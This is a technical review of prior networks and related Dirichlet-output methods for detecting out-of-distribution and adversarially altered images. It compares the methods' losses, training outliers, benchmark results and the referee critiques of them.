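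Two referees questioned the sigmoid as a stand-in for precision. It works well for small α_c, because α_c/(1 + α_c) is close to α_c, and one of the referees accepted the choice after the rebuttal on roughly these grounds. For large values it can be a poor substitute. The Dirichlet (100, 0.01, 0.01) has a much higher precision than the flat Dirichlet (100 against 3) but a lower average sigmoid (0.34 against 0.50). On ordinary data, the regularizer therefore favours high parameters for all the classes, including the wrong ones, more than it favours high precision.

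A direct reward for α_0 needs some limit, because it would otherwise grow without bound and could outweigh the cross-entropy. The other referee agreed but asked why Nandy and colleagues had bounded each logit instead of the precision, and did not find the answer fully convincing.

### Results against reverse KL

The new loss detected outliers better than reverse KL when CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet served as the ordinary data, and one referee described the scores as mostly near-perfect. The reverse-KL network had little room for improvement on CIFAR-10 but much more on CIFAR-100.

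The negative version also reversed the direction of differential entropy, with an AUROC as low as about 5%. This follows from the formula, which gives −188 at (0.01, 0.01, 0.01), far below the −3.46 of a three-way tie or the −7.27 of a clear input under the 2019 targets. A detector that flags high values would therefore miss almost every outlier, while one that flags low values would have an AUROC of about 95%. MI and precision keep their usual direction, but anyone who changes the outlier target should check the direction of differential entropy before using it.

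Nandy and colleagues use the inversion by plotting the logarithm of minus the differential entropy against maximum probability. Together, the two scores separate correct predictions, mistakes and outliers. Maximum probability is high only for correct predictions, and differential entropy is by far the most negative for outliers. A referee pointed out that the paper gave no rule for deciding whether an uncertain input is a likely mistake or an outlier, which a user would need in order to send ambiguous images to an expert and discard outliers.

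Detection of misclassified images did not improve, and one referee noted that it sometimes dropped significantly. This is awkward for a method meant to tell mistakes from outliers, but the metric may partly explain the result. The main table used the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the share of positives. On CIFAR-10, the reverse-KL network misclassified 9.4% of the test images and the new network 5.6%. With mistakes as the positive class, a random score would get 9.4% on the first network and 5.6% on the second, so the measure favours the less accurate network. In their rebuttal, Nandy and colleagues argued for AUROC instead. The referee wondered why they had then used the precision-recall measure in the paper.

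### Reverse KL with a target of 0.1

If a precision below the flat value helps, the simplest change would be to keep reverse KL and lower its outlier target. Nandy and colleagues tried this by setting every parameter of that target to 0.1 instead of 1, but detection got worse. They explained that such a target leads to uncontrolled values of the concentration parameters.

This cannot be right for the whole loss, because KL[Dir(α) || Dir(0.1, …, 0.1)] is zero when every α_c is 0.1 and positive everywhere else. Only one part of the loss falls without bound. With three classes and every parameter equal to a, the part that contains the target falls like −1.8/a as a approaches zero, but the other part, the negative differential entropy, rises like 2/a and more than cancels it. As long as the parameters are equal, minimizing the loss moves them steadily down to 0.1 and no further.

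The problem may be outputs with unequal parameters. A Dirichlet whose parameters are all 0.1 has a peak in every corner of the simplex, and reverse KL penalizes a model only lightly for covering one peak and missing the rest. The table shows the outlier loss for three classes under both targets.

| Output on an outlier | Loss, target 1 | Loss, target 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp at the centre, (33, 33, 33) | 2.73 | 6.09 |
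| Sharp at a corner, (97, 1, 1) | 6.50 | 3.53 |
| Sharper at a corner, (97, 0.1, 0.1) | 22.5 | 1.87 |
| Flat, (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 2.31 |
| Low precision, (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 12.3 | 0 |

With the lower target, an outlier that the network assigns to one class with 99.8% probability has a lower loss (1.87) than one with a flat output (2.31). The gap is wider with ten classes, where the losses are about 5.5 and 9.9.

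The gradients support the same conclusion. Starting from (97, 1, 1), the flat target lowers the largest logit and raises the other two. The target of 0.1 lowers all three, but it lowers the two small ones more than twice as fast as the large one, so the network at first becomes more confident that the outlier belongs to the first class. The network can still reach the minimum eventually, but the loss falls gradually over a long distance.

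This is the same problem as the multi-peaked target of 2018, now in the target for outliers. The flat target has no peaks, but lowering its parameters below 1 creates several. The loss of Nandy and colleagues avoids the problem because its cross-entropy acts directly on the class probabilities. With parameters (97, 0.1, 0.1), that term is 4.59, well above its minimum of 1.10. Nobody has confirmed that this is why the ablation failed, but it would explain how a low target can help under one loss and hurt under another.

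### How fair the comparison was

Nandy and colleagues trained their reverse-KL networks only with Adam, a widely used optimizer. These networks reached 90.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.4% for the new loss. The gap probably comes more from the training than from reverse KL. When Malinin and Gales used Adam for every model in 2019, the reverse-KL network was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one.

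The gap matters for outlier detection too. Malinin and Gales expected better classification to improve detection, because a better classifier captures more clearly what counts as ordinary. Some of the new loss's advantage on CIFAR-10 could therefore come from better training.

The two losses also differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the target. One has explicit cross-entropy and a bounded regularizer, and the other has a KL divergence with fixed targets. The referee who doubted the derivation also made this point, writing that the better scores could not be credited to fixing a problem the paper had assumed. Comparing the positive and negative versions is a better test because they share the form of the loss, but neither aims at the flat Dirichlet. The missing experiment would keep the cross-entropy, the optimizer and the training outliers the same, and change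 only the value at which the outlier parameters settle.

Another referee objected to the use of STL-10 as a source of outliers for CIFAR-10, because the two datasets share many classes. A detector that flags an STL-10 aeroplane is responding to a change in the style of the picture, and the classifier might well have labelled it correctly.

The conference accepted the paper as a borderline case, with three referees mildly in favour and one mildly against. The area chair called the idea elegant and novel but asked Nandy and colleagues to better justify their design choices.

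### Later uses of lower targets

Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2021) applied the negative version to retinal screening in *Distributional Shifts in Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*. A screening network decides from a photograph of the retina whether the patient needs a referral for diabetic eye disease. It can make mistakes on photographs from another clinic, and an ordinary classifier may confidently recommend a referral from a picture that does not show an eye.

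They trained a separate detector on 89,413 retina images from a Singapore screening programme. Its training outliers were 25,000 ordinary photographs from ImageNet, with a weight λ of −1.0, and 1,200 retina images from Kaggle, with a weight of −0.2. They set the threshold on MI so that it flagged 5% of the Singapore test images. The table gives the percentage of each outlier set that the detector flagged, next to the percentage flagged using the entropy of an ordinary classifier with its own 5% threshold.

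| Test images | Ordinary classifier, entropy | Detector, MI |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (everyday objects) | 0.3 | 100 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 1.2 | 100 |
| Textures | 1.7 | 97.7 |
| Kaggle retina images | 1.2 | 90.9 |
| Messidor retina images | 2.3 | 17.1 |
| Mayuri retina images | 6.1 | 21.4 |

The detector flagged nearly all the pictures that were not retinas, and most of the retina images from the source that had supplied some of its training outliers. It flagged only about a fifth of the retina images from the two sources not used in training. Even with a threshold that flagged 10% of the Singapore images, the figures for those two sources rose only to 31% and 35%. The negative weights clearly work in practice, but Nandy and colleagues did not train a detector with a flat target on the same images, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the lower precision helped.

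Evidential deep learning has its own version of the question. In the 2018 method of Sensoy and colleagues, a network with no evidence outputs the flat Dirichlet. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) argues that the theory behind the method does not require this. The paper replaces the fixed total of K with an adjustable prior weight W. If no class is favoured in advance, the parameters become

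α_c = e_c + W/K

and any W below K puts the no-evidence output below the flat value.

The paper's reason is that when all the evidence is for one class, the ratio of that evidence to W limits how probable the class can be. This reason does not involve ambiguous inputs. With 100 classes and an evidence of 100 for one of them, the probability of that class is 0.51 if W = 100, but 0.91 if W = 10. The same difficulty with many classes narrows the gap between a prior network's targets. The change affects what the network outputs when it has found no evidence, but does not give it a target for outliers during training.

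## Detection of outliers unlike those used in training

The reverse-KL loss sets a target output for ordinary data and for training outliers, but does not constrain the output for other inputs. How well a prior network detects other outliers therefore depends on how it generalizes, and results range from perfect to little better than guessing.

### The CIFAR-100 result of 2019

Malinin and Gales also trained reverse-KL networks with CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data and TinyImageNet as the training outliers. Scored by mutual information (MI), these networks detected LSUN with an AUROC of 100.0% and SVHN with 84.8%, compared with 85.6% and 78.9% for an ensemble of five ordinary classifiers. They were worse than the ensemble at detecting CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 57.8% compared with 76.5%.

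Malinin and Gales attributed the gap between the prior network and the ensemble to the classifier and the training outliers rather than the loss. They expected a more accurate classifier to capture ordinary data better, and a more suitable set of outliers to contrast better with that data. Accuracy can't explain much of the gap, though, since the prior network was almost as accurate as the ensemble.

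The training outliers are a more likely cause. An ideal reverse-KL network ranks inputs by precision as a classifier trained to separate in-distribution images from outliers would, so it only has to learn what distinguishes CIFAR-100 from TinyImageNet. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are the same size and come from the same collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. Dataset-wide differences between CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet will therefore tend to make CIFAR-10 look in-distribution.

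Bitterwolf and colleagues saw the same pattern in a classifier that directly separates ordinary data from outliers. They took their training outliers from OpenImages, a set of nearly nine million photographs, and shrank them to the size of the CIFAR images. The table lists their AUROCs below those of Malinin and Gales. All of these results use CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data.

| Detector | Training outliers | LSUN | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
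|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | none | 85.6 | 78.9 | 76.5 |
| Reverse KL, MI | TinyImageNet | 100.0 | 84.8 | 57.8 |
| Ordinary classifier, confidence | none | 79.1 | 82.3 | 76.1 |
| In-or-out classifier | OpenImages | 100.0 | 97.4 | 47.8 |
| Outlier Exposure, confidence | OpenImages | 100.0 | 89.5 | 76.0 |

The in-or-out classifier shared all but its last layer with an ordinary classifier, whose confidence detected CIFAR-10 outliers with an AUROC of 75.8%. The shared layers therefore contained information useful for detecting these outliers, but the in-or-out output did not use it.

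Outlier Exposure does better on CIFAR-10 because its score includes that information. With w(x) again standing for the ideal in-or-out probability, Bitterwolf and colleagues show that its ideal confidence is

w(x) × max_c p(c | x) + (1 − w(x))/K

An uncertain class prediction lowers this score even if w(x) is wrongly close to 1. In the table, the method drops to the level of an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, while the in-or-out classifier drops to chance.

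Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the product w(x) × max_c p(c | x) as the safest score when the test outliers are unknown. A prior network already outputs an equivalent score, its largest concentration parameter. When γ = 1 and both sources are equally common, the ideal value of this parameter is 1 + β × w(x) × max_c p(c | x), which ranks inputs exactly as the product does. Malinin and Gales reported only MI on these images, and Nandy and colleagues left the largest parameter out of their comparison of scores, so neither paper shows whether using it would have avoided the poor CIFAR-10 result. This score would also make ambiguous ordinary images look more like outliers, which prior networks were meant to avoid.

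### What makes a good set of training outliers

Malinin and Gales ended their paper by calling for research into the choice of training outliers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, had already studied the question for ordinary softmax classifiers. Their loss is

L = E_ordinary[ −ln p(y | x) ] + λ × E_outliers[ −(1/K) Σ_c ln p(c | x) ]

The second term is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. For images, λ was 0.5. Classifiers that had already been trained were trained with this loss for ten more passes through the data. The outliers for the CIFAR classifiers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, excluding images that also appear in CIFAR. For TinyImageNet, they came from a 22,000-class version of ImageNet, excluding the thousand classes from which TinyImageNet is drawn.

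Training on outliers improved detection even when the test outliers did not resemble the training outliers. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers got better at detecting emojis. Averaged over many kinds of test outliers, AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10, from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 64.9% to 92.2% on TinyImageNet. On text, using Wikipedia sentences as training outliers raised the AUROC of a film-review classifier from 61.6% to 89.3%.

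These gains depended on real and varied outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues used distorted copies of the ordinary images instead, the classifier quickly memorized the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. Images from a generative adversarial network trained to produce examples near class boundaries helped slightly, raising the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 89.6%. Further training on real outliers raised it to 97.2%.

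The variety of training outliers mattered more than their number. CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with outliers from 10, 30 and 50 classes of CIFAR-100 had average AUC-PRs of 78.5%, 85.1% and 85.3%. Adding the remaining classes barely helped. Using only 50,000 of the 80 Million Tiny Images hardly reduced performance.

Training outliers also need to be close enough to the ordinary data that the network can't separate the two by some trivial feature. In their text experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues improved detection significantly by processing the outliers to look more like the ordinary text. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn about the same problem in images. If the two training sets are resized with different interpolation methods, a classifier trained to separate them can reach 100% training accuracy from that difference alone and learn nothing that carries over to other outliers.

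However, training on outliers closer to the in-distribution data does not always improve detection. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to the outliers that the classifier found hardest, it became better at detecting the hardest test outliers but slightly worse at detecting plain noise.

They report that CIFAR-10, with its ten classes, hardly helps as a source of training outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier, which is hard to reconcile with later work. In 2020, Nandy and colleagues used the same pair, and Outlier Exposure raised the AUROC on TinyImageNet from 68.8% to 89.5%. The two groups used different networks and different test outliers, and either could explain the discrepancy.

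### Posterior Network

Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, argue for abandoning training outliers altogether. They have four objections to the way prior networks use them:

- Developers often have no outliers to train on, since outliers are by definition inputs that they are unlikely to have observed. This is most convincing for data such as sensor readings. For photographs and text, large public collections are easy to find.
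- No finite dataset can represent everything outside the ordinary data, so they call the attempt "hopeless". That seems too strong given the house-number classifier that learned to detect emojis, although the 57.8% on CIFAR-10 shows how badly it can go.
- A prior network can output any concentration parameters on a new kind of input, so it may be extremely certain far from all its training data. Nothing in the loss rules this out.
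- The parameters can fall below 1, which they call degenerate. On an ordinary input this would be a fault. On an outlier it makes detection by precision easier, and Nandy and colleagues deliberately trained for it in the same year.

Their alternative computes the Dirichlet in three steps:

1. An encoder network turns the input x into a short vector z, by default of six numbers.
2. For each class c, a normalizing flow computes the probability density p(z | c). A normalizing flow is a chain of invertible functions that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one and keeps the total probability at 1.
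3. The concentration parameter is α_c = 1 + N_c × p(z | c), where N_c is the number of training examples of class c.

The encoder and the flows are trained together to minimize the average cross-entropy under the Dirichlet minus 0.00001 times the Dirichlet's differential entropy. Up to a constant factor, this is the ordinary-data part of the reverse-KL loss with β = 100,000, so the model differs from a prior network mainly in its architecture.

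The method doesn't need training on outliers because a density must integrate to 1, so raising it where the ordinary data lies forces it down elsewhere. Suppose z is a single number, and a class with 5,000 examples follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The class's concentration parameter is 1,996 at the centre, 23 at three standard deviations away, and 1.007 at five. Far from every class, all the parameters approach 1 and the Dirichlet becomes flat.

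Adding up the classes gives a precision of K + N × p(z), where N is the total number of training examples. This is closely related to the ideal prior network's precision, K + β × w(x). Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that ranking inputs by density is the same as ranking them with an ideal in-or-out classifier whose training outliers are uniform noise. Posterior Network therefore behaves like a detector trained against uniform noise in the space of z instead of the space of images.

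Working in the smaller space avoids a known failure of density models fitted to pixels. Hendrycks and colleagues fitted one to CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 15.8% on SVHN, which means that the model usually assigned higher density to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 test images. But the guarantee now covers only z. The loss doesn't prevent the encoder from mapping a shoe and a handwritten seven to the same vector, in which case both get the same high precision.

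### Prior networks trained on noise and on clothing

Charpentier and colleagues trained two groups of reverse-KL networks on MNIST digits, one with uniform noise as the training outliers and the other with FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing). The test outliers were FashionMNIST, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and unscaled versions of both, with pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1. The table gives the AUC-PR in per cent, with precision as the score and digits as the positive class.

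| Test outliers | Reverse KL, noise | Reverse KL, FashionMNIST | Posterior Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMNIST | 53.8 | 78.1 | 94.6 |
| FashionMNIST | 72.2 | 100.0 | 97.2 |
| KMNIST, unscaled | 8.9 | 9.1 | 100.0 |
| FashionMNIST, unscaled | 9.0 | 87.5 | 100.0 |

AUC-PR depends on the proportions of digits and outliers in the test set, so these figures need a reference point. Charpentier and colleagues held out 14,000 digits. If they tested on all 70,000 images of each outlier set, a random score would get 16.7%, and the worst possible ranking, which would rate every outlier as more ordinary than every digit, would get 8.8%. In that case, 53.8% is well above chance, and 9% means the network almost exactly reversed the correct order.

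The reversal probably has the same cause as the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks on scaled-up inputs. The precision is a sum of exponentials of the logits, so it grows rapidly if even one logit rises and shrinks towards zero only if all of them fall. Training on clothing apparently made all the logits fall for most clothing, even at 255 times the brightness, but not for Japanese characters. The practical risk is small because a developer could catch unscaled images by checking the range of pixel values, but the result shows that a prior network's precision can be highest on inputs that look nothing like its training data.

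Uniform noise makes a poor set of training outliers, which puts the first column at a disadvantage. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained an in-or-out classifier to separate CIFAR-10 from uniform noise. Its loss was close to zero within a few passes and it detected noise perfectly, but its AUROC on seven other kinds of outliers averaged 45.9%, slightly worse than guessing. Charpentier and colleagues chose noise because using the actual test outliers would have been unfair, but training on a third dataset would also have been fair.

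The prior networks trained with FashionMNIST's clothing images as outliers give a better comparison, and Posterior Network still leads them by 16 points on KMNIST. This comparison may still understate what a prior network can do, because FashionMNIST has only ten classes and Hendrycks and colleagues found that variety in the training outliers matters. Classifier accuracy is not a problem here, since both methods reach about 99%.

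The reverse-KL network that Charpentier and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 was evidently badly trained. With the VGG-16 architecture, it classified only 65% of the test images correctly, compared with 85% for Posterior Network. Malinin and Gales had reached 92.5% with a similar network. Charpentier and colleagues trained on 36,000 images instead of the usual 50,000, but that can hardly account for so large a drop. The reverse-KL network's AUC-PR of 49.4% on SVHN, against 77.7% for Posterior Network, is therefore weak evidence of how well the method detects outliers.

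Their strongest evidence comes from tabular data. The Segment dataset describes patches of outdoor photographs by 18 measurements, and Charpentier and colleagues kept the "sky" class out of training to use as outliers. Posterior Network and the reverse-KL network, again trained on noise, were equally accurate on the other classes, at about 96%. On the sky patches, Posterior Network had an AUC-PR of 98.1%, while the reverse-KL network had 51.0%, about what a random score would get. Without the normalizing flows, Posterior Network's AUC-PR fell to 35.5%, while its accuracy dropped only to 93.1%. Its outlier detection therefore depended on the flows' density estimates, and a Dirichlet output was not enough without either those estimates or useful training outliers.

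### The Dirichlet or the outliers?

Nandy and colleagues trained several methods on the same outliers, which allows a more direct answer for images. The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data. Training outliers, for the methods that used them, came from CIFAR-10.

| Method and score | Training outliers | TinyImageNet | LSUN | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, maximum probability | no | 68.8 | 72.5 | 62.8 |
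| Evidential deep learning, MI | no | 72.8 | 72.8 | 73.7 |
| Outlier Exposure, maximum probability | yes | 89.5 | 92.2 | 79.7 |
| Reverse KL, MI | yes | 83.8 | 89.3 | 76.9 |
| In-or-out classifier | yes | 84.8 | 91.2 | 65.4 |
| Sigmoid regularizer, negative version, MI | yes | 94.5 | 96.5 | 85.2 |

Most of the improvement on TinyImageNet and LSUN comes from training on outliers. Adding outliers to the training of a plain softmax classifier improves detection by about 20 points. Evidential deep learning, which uses a Dirichlet output but no outliers, gains 4 points on TinyImageNet and almost nothing on LSUN.

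On textures, by contrast, evidential deep learning gains 11 points without training on any outliers. With differential entropy as its score, it reaches 78.1%, ahead of the reverse-KL network. Close-up photographs of surfaces have little in common with the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, so it makes sense that these training outliers help less.

With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data, the reverse-KL network scores 2 to 6 points below Outlier Exposure on all five outlier sets that Nandy and colleagues tested. With TinyImageNet, it scores up to 8.5 points lower, or up to 5.3 lower if predictive entropy replaces MI. The two methods used the same optimizer in these experiments and were about equally accurate, so poor training is an unlikely explanation. With CIFAR-10, the two methods are within a point of each other on every outlier set. The larger shortfall on datasets with more classes is consistent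 with the narrow gap between the reverse-KL targets when there are many classes, but nobody has shown that the gap is the cause.

Controlling the precision can still help. The regularized loss of Nandy and colleagues becomes Outlier Exposure when both of its weights, λ_in and λ_out, are zero, so raising them from zero shows the effect of controlling precision. On TinyImageNet, the AUROC rises from 89.5% to 91.1% if the loss only lowers the logits on outliers, to 93.6% if it only raises them on ordinary data, and to 94.5% if it does both. Outlier Exposure gets 91.2% with entropy as the score, so part of the first gain comes from the choice of score. Most of the benefit comes from higher precision on ordinary images. Pushing outliers below the flat Dirichlet, which Nandy and colleagues argued for, adds only 0.9 points to that.

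The in-or-out classifier and the reverse-KL network mostly get similar results, as the theory predicts. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, the classifier matches or beats the reverse-KL network on all five outlier sets. With CIFAR-100, the classifier is 1 to 2.4 points ahead on four of the sets and 11.5 points behind on Textures.

Nandy and colleagues explain why such a classifier can fail. They trained one to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 and another with the roles reversed. Because the two tasks differ only in their labels, they argue, an unfamiliar image that one classifier treats as an outlier should be treated as in-distribution by the other. This is a little too simple, because the image can also lie between the two datasets. TinyImageNet seems to do so, with an AUROC of 99.0% for one classifier and 84.8% for the other. Textures got 99.7% and 65.4%, so the classifiers apparently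 placed them close to CIFAR-100. Class labels help in such cases because a reverse-KL network must also learn to recognize a hundred kinds of object, and a texture image, such as a photograph of a brick wall, matches none of them.

Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a case in which a classifier needs a separate signal for outliers. The classifier has to identify the country that issued a one-euro coin, which has a national design on one side and a design shared by all countries on the other. A photograph of the shared side is in-distribution, but every country is equally likely. If the training outliers are poker chips, Outlier Exposure teaches the classifier to give every country the same probability for a poker chip. That is also the right answer for the shared side, so the classifier's confidence is the same for both and can't be used to separate them.

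In theory, a prior network can distinguish the common side of a coin from a poker chip. With 20 countries and β = 100, the ideal concentration parameters are all 6 for the common side and all 1 for the chip. The class probabilities are identical, but the precision is 120 for the common side and 20 for the chip. Prior networks were designed for this situation, though the standard image datasets contain few examples of it. A binary classifier trained to separate in-distribution inputs from outliers would handle it just as well.

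### How new the test outliers were

Several of the test sets overlap with the training data, which makes the results harder to interpret. A referee criticized the overlap between STL-10 and CIFAR-10, which share nine of their ten classes; the exceptions are monkeys in STL-10 and frogs in CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, the in-or-out classifier has the best AUROC on STL-10, 93.7%, against 85.3% for the regularized network and 82.2% for reverse KL. If only new classes count as outliers, that ranking should be reversed. When CIFAR-100 is the ordinary data and CIFAR-10 supplies the training outliers, the nine shared classes appear in training as outliers, so STL-10 is hardly an unseen test.

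TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100 also share classes, including lions, bees, snails and chimpanzees. The CIFAR-100 network of 2019 had to learn a sharp Dirichlet for lions from CIFAR-100 and a flat one for lions from TinyImageNet. It could separate them only by differences in how the pictures look, such as framing or image sharpness. Such training encourages a network to recognize which dataset a picture comes from instead of what it shows, which would explain both the perfect score on LSUN and the poor one on CIFAR-10.

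The TinyImageNet results of Nandy and colleagues show this problem most clearly. TinyImageNet, STL-10 and CIFAR-10 all include cats, dogs and cars, so a detector of new classes should perform about equally well on STL-10 and CIFAR-10. Outlier Exposure scored 100.0% on STL-10 and 91.3% on CIFAR-10, and reverse KL scored 99.6% and 82.8%. An ordinary classifier trained without outliers scored lower on STL-10 than on CIFAR-10 (67.7% against 76.9%).

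The network was trained on classes that include cats and dogs, so a perfect score in detecting other pictures of cats and dogs as outliers must depend on something besides the classes. One plausible explanation is how the images were prepared. STL-10's photographs and the random photographs used as training outliers both come from ImageNet and had to be shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, whereas the CIFAR images had to be enlarged. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that the makers of TinyImageNet cropped its pictures around the labelled object, which may not be true of the random photographs.

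LSUN results deserve similar caution, since its large photographs have to be shrunk a great deal to match CIFAR. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors with a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-100 images. Outlier Exposure accepted none of the LSUN classrooms after training on shrunken OpenImages photographs, but 24% of them after training on 80 Million Tiny Images. The in-or-out classifier accepted none and 22%, respectively. The difference could come from traces of shrinking that OpenImages and LSUN share, or from the many indoor scenes that OpenImages probably contains. The test also used only 300 classroom pictures.

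### Near outliers

The flaws in the test sets mostly make detection look easier than it is. Near outliers, which differ from the ordinary data only in class, are a stricter test. The two CIFAR datasets are a good source of them because their images share a style. The next table shows the percentage of outliers that Bitterwolf and colleagues' detectors wrongly accepted as ordinary, at a threshold that accepted 95% of the ordinary images.

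| Ordinary data | Test outliers | Training outliers | Ordinary classifier | Outlier Exposure | In-or-out classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | OpenImages | 60 | 54 | 78 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 63 | 26 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | OpenImages | 81 | 85 | 95 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 82 | 80 | 82 |

Outlier training gives a large improvement in only one of the four settings, where the training outliers come from the same image collection as CIFAR-100. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the CIFAR images, but the rest of the collection has the same style and many of the same subjects, so CIFAR-100 resembles the training outliers much more than its role as a test set suggests. The collection is no longer an option for new work because its creators withdrew it after other researchers found offensive images in it.

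With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data, even those outliers made almost no difference. A network that must accept a hundred varied classes can less easily reject ten more, particularly when some of them, such as trucks, closely resemble classes it must accept. Li and colleagues found the same general problem in the larger ImageNet classifiers they tested in 2025.

Detecting outliers unlike those used in training also matters in medical use, because the developer of a screening system can't know in advance which clinics' cameras the photographs will come from. The retinal screening detector of 2021 missed most retina photographs from sources that had supplied none of its training outliers.

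## Inputs altered to mislead the detector

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make a network give the wrong output. The alteration can target the predicted class, the outlier score or both. Testing on a second dataset measures how well a score works on pictures that weren't chosen to fool it, while an attack searches near each picture for the worst input. Prior networks trained without attacks do badly against such attacks on photographs. Training on attacks helped in 2019, but later researchers don't seem to have retested that defence.

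### Attacked images as training outliers

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, argued that natural images lie on a thin surface in the space of possible images, and that a small alteration will probably push an image off it. On this view, an attacked photograph of a dog is an outlier even though a person still sees a dog. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with forward KL, using CIFAR-100 images and attacked CIFAR-10 images as outliers with a flat target.

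An attack on a system with a detector succeeds only if it changes the predicted class and goes unflagged, so evaluating attacks required a new measure, the joint success rate. This is the share of attacks that do both, at the detection threshold where it equals the share of ordinary images wrongly flagged. If every attack changes the class and the detector's score doesn't separate attacked images from ordinary ones, the rate is 0.5. It is higher if attacked images tend to score as less unusual than ordinary ones.

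The joint success rate of attacks that ignored the detector rose above 0.9 for an ordinary network and for dropout. It peaked at 0.8 for a prior network trained only on CIFAR-100 outliers and at 0.15 for one also trained on attacks. Attacks that took the detector into account made the attack-trained network predict the target class about 40% of the time, and lowered AUROC by only about 10 points. Malinin and Gales prematurely concluded that, with appropriate uncertainty measures, attacks "are not a great security concern". These attacks ran for at most 100 steps, and a year later they found that a different attack worked better against prior networks.

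### The right class with low precision

A flat target tells the network nothing about the class of an attacked image. For the reverse-KL loss of 2019, Malinin and Gales chose a target that keeps the right class, with β = 1 for attacked images and β = 100 for ordinary ones. With ten classes, the targets compare as follows:

| Input | Target | Precision | Probability of the right class | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
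| Ordinary image | (101, 1, …, 1) | 110 | 0.92 | 0.035 |
| Attacked image | (2, 1, …, 1) | 11 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Flat Dirichlet | (1, 1, …, 1) | 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 |

A network that met these targets would classify an attacked image correctly by a small margin and still flag it. Malinin and Gales describe this approach as a generalization of adversarial training, the standard defence, in which a network learns the correct labels of attacked images without a target for its uncertainty.

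The attacked images had a weight γ of 30. With this weight, the ideal precision where ordinary and attacked images are equally common is about 14, which is much closer to the target for attacked images than to the target for ordinary ones. The detector would therefore probably raise a false alarm on an ordinary image that resembles attacked ones.

They argue that an attacker who wants to go unnoticed must match both the relative and the absolute size of the logits, because shifting every logit equally changes the precision but not the class probabilities. The defensive training makes this harder by lowering precision around attacked images.

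The first half of this argument is weaker than it sounds. With ten classes, an attacker has to match only nine independent probabilities and the precision, and can change 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image to do so, so most of the protection would have to come from the training.

### Results after 1,000 steps

Malinin and Gales trained on one-step attacks, which take little computation, and tested on stronger attacks of up to 1,000 steps. The stronger attacks had full access to the network and could change each pixel value by up to 30 of its 255 levels. On CIFAR-10, the joint success rate after 1,000 steps was 0.25 for the prior network and 0.5 for an ordinary network, a conventionally adversarially trained one, and dropout versions of both. The gain on CIFAR-100 was smaller, though attacks still needed many more steps than against the other defences. Attacks computed on a separately trained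 copy of the network failed entirely on both datasets.

A rate of 0.25 is an improvement, but it does not make the system secure. At that threshold the detector also flags a quarter of all ordinary images. The rate alone does not show that the detector works, because a score that could not distinguish attacks from ordinary images would also give 0.25 if only a third of the attacks changed the class.

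The attack is a bigger concern. Malinin and Gales tried matching only the class probabilities and matching the whole Dirichlet, and reported the first version because it was more successful. They suggest that the second was hard to optimize because sharp Dirichlets in different corners barely overlap. The main results therefore come from an attack that didn't directly constrain the absolute size of the logits, even though the detector's score, MI, depends on it. A different way of matching the Dirichlet might work better.

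Malinin and Gales acknowledge that they tested only attacks that limit the change to each pixel value. In an appendix, they add a version that limits the overall size of the change, and this version was marginally more successful. They left two stronger published attacks to future work because adapting them to prior networks was not straightforward.

### Four Dirichlet models under attack

In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues ran a broader test on four models with Dirichlet outputs: a prior network, Posterior Network, an evidential network and a network distilled from an ensemble. In their main tests, none of the models had been trained on attacked inputs.

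One set of attacks targeted the predicted class, and the table shows the results on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0. The radius appears to be the overall (Euclidean) size of the change. If so, a change spread evenly across the image alters each pixel value by less than 2% of its range. AUC-PR measures how well precision separates right predictions from wrong ones, and all figures are in per cent.

| Model | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | AUC-PR, no attack | AUC-PR, attacked |
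|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network | 88.2 | 37.9 | 92.9 | 24.9 |
| Posterior Network | 89.5 | 2.2 | 98.7 | 1.2 |
| Evidential network | 89.8 | 2.7 | 97.9 | 4.0 |
| Distilled ensemble | 86.1 | 1.5 | 97.6 | 0.8 |

Much of the prior network's fall in AUC-PR from 92.9% to 24.9% reflects its loss of accuracy. Correct predictions are the positive class here, so a random score has an AUC-PR equal to the accuracy. Without an attack, Dirichlet precision beats a random score by 4.7 points. Under attack it is 13 points worse than a random score, so the network tends to be more certain when it is wrong. The prior network also kept far more of its accuracy than the other three.

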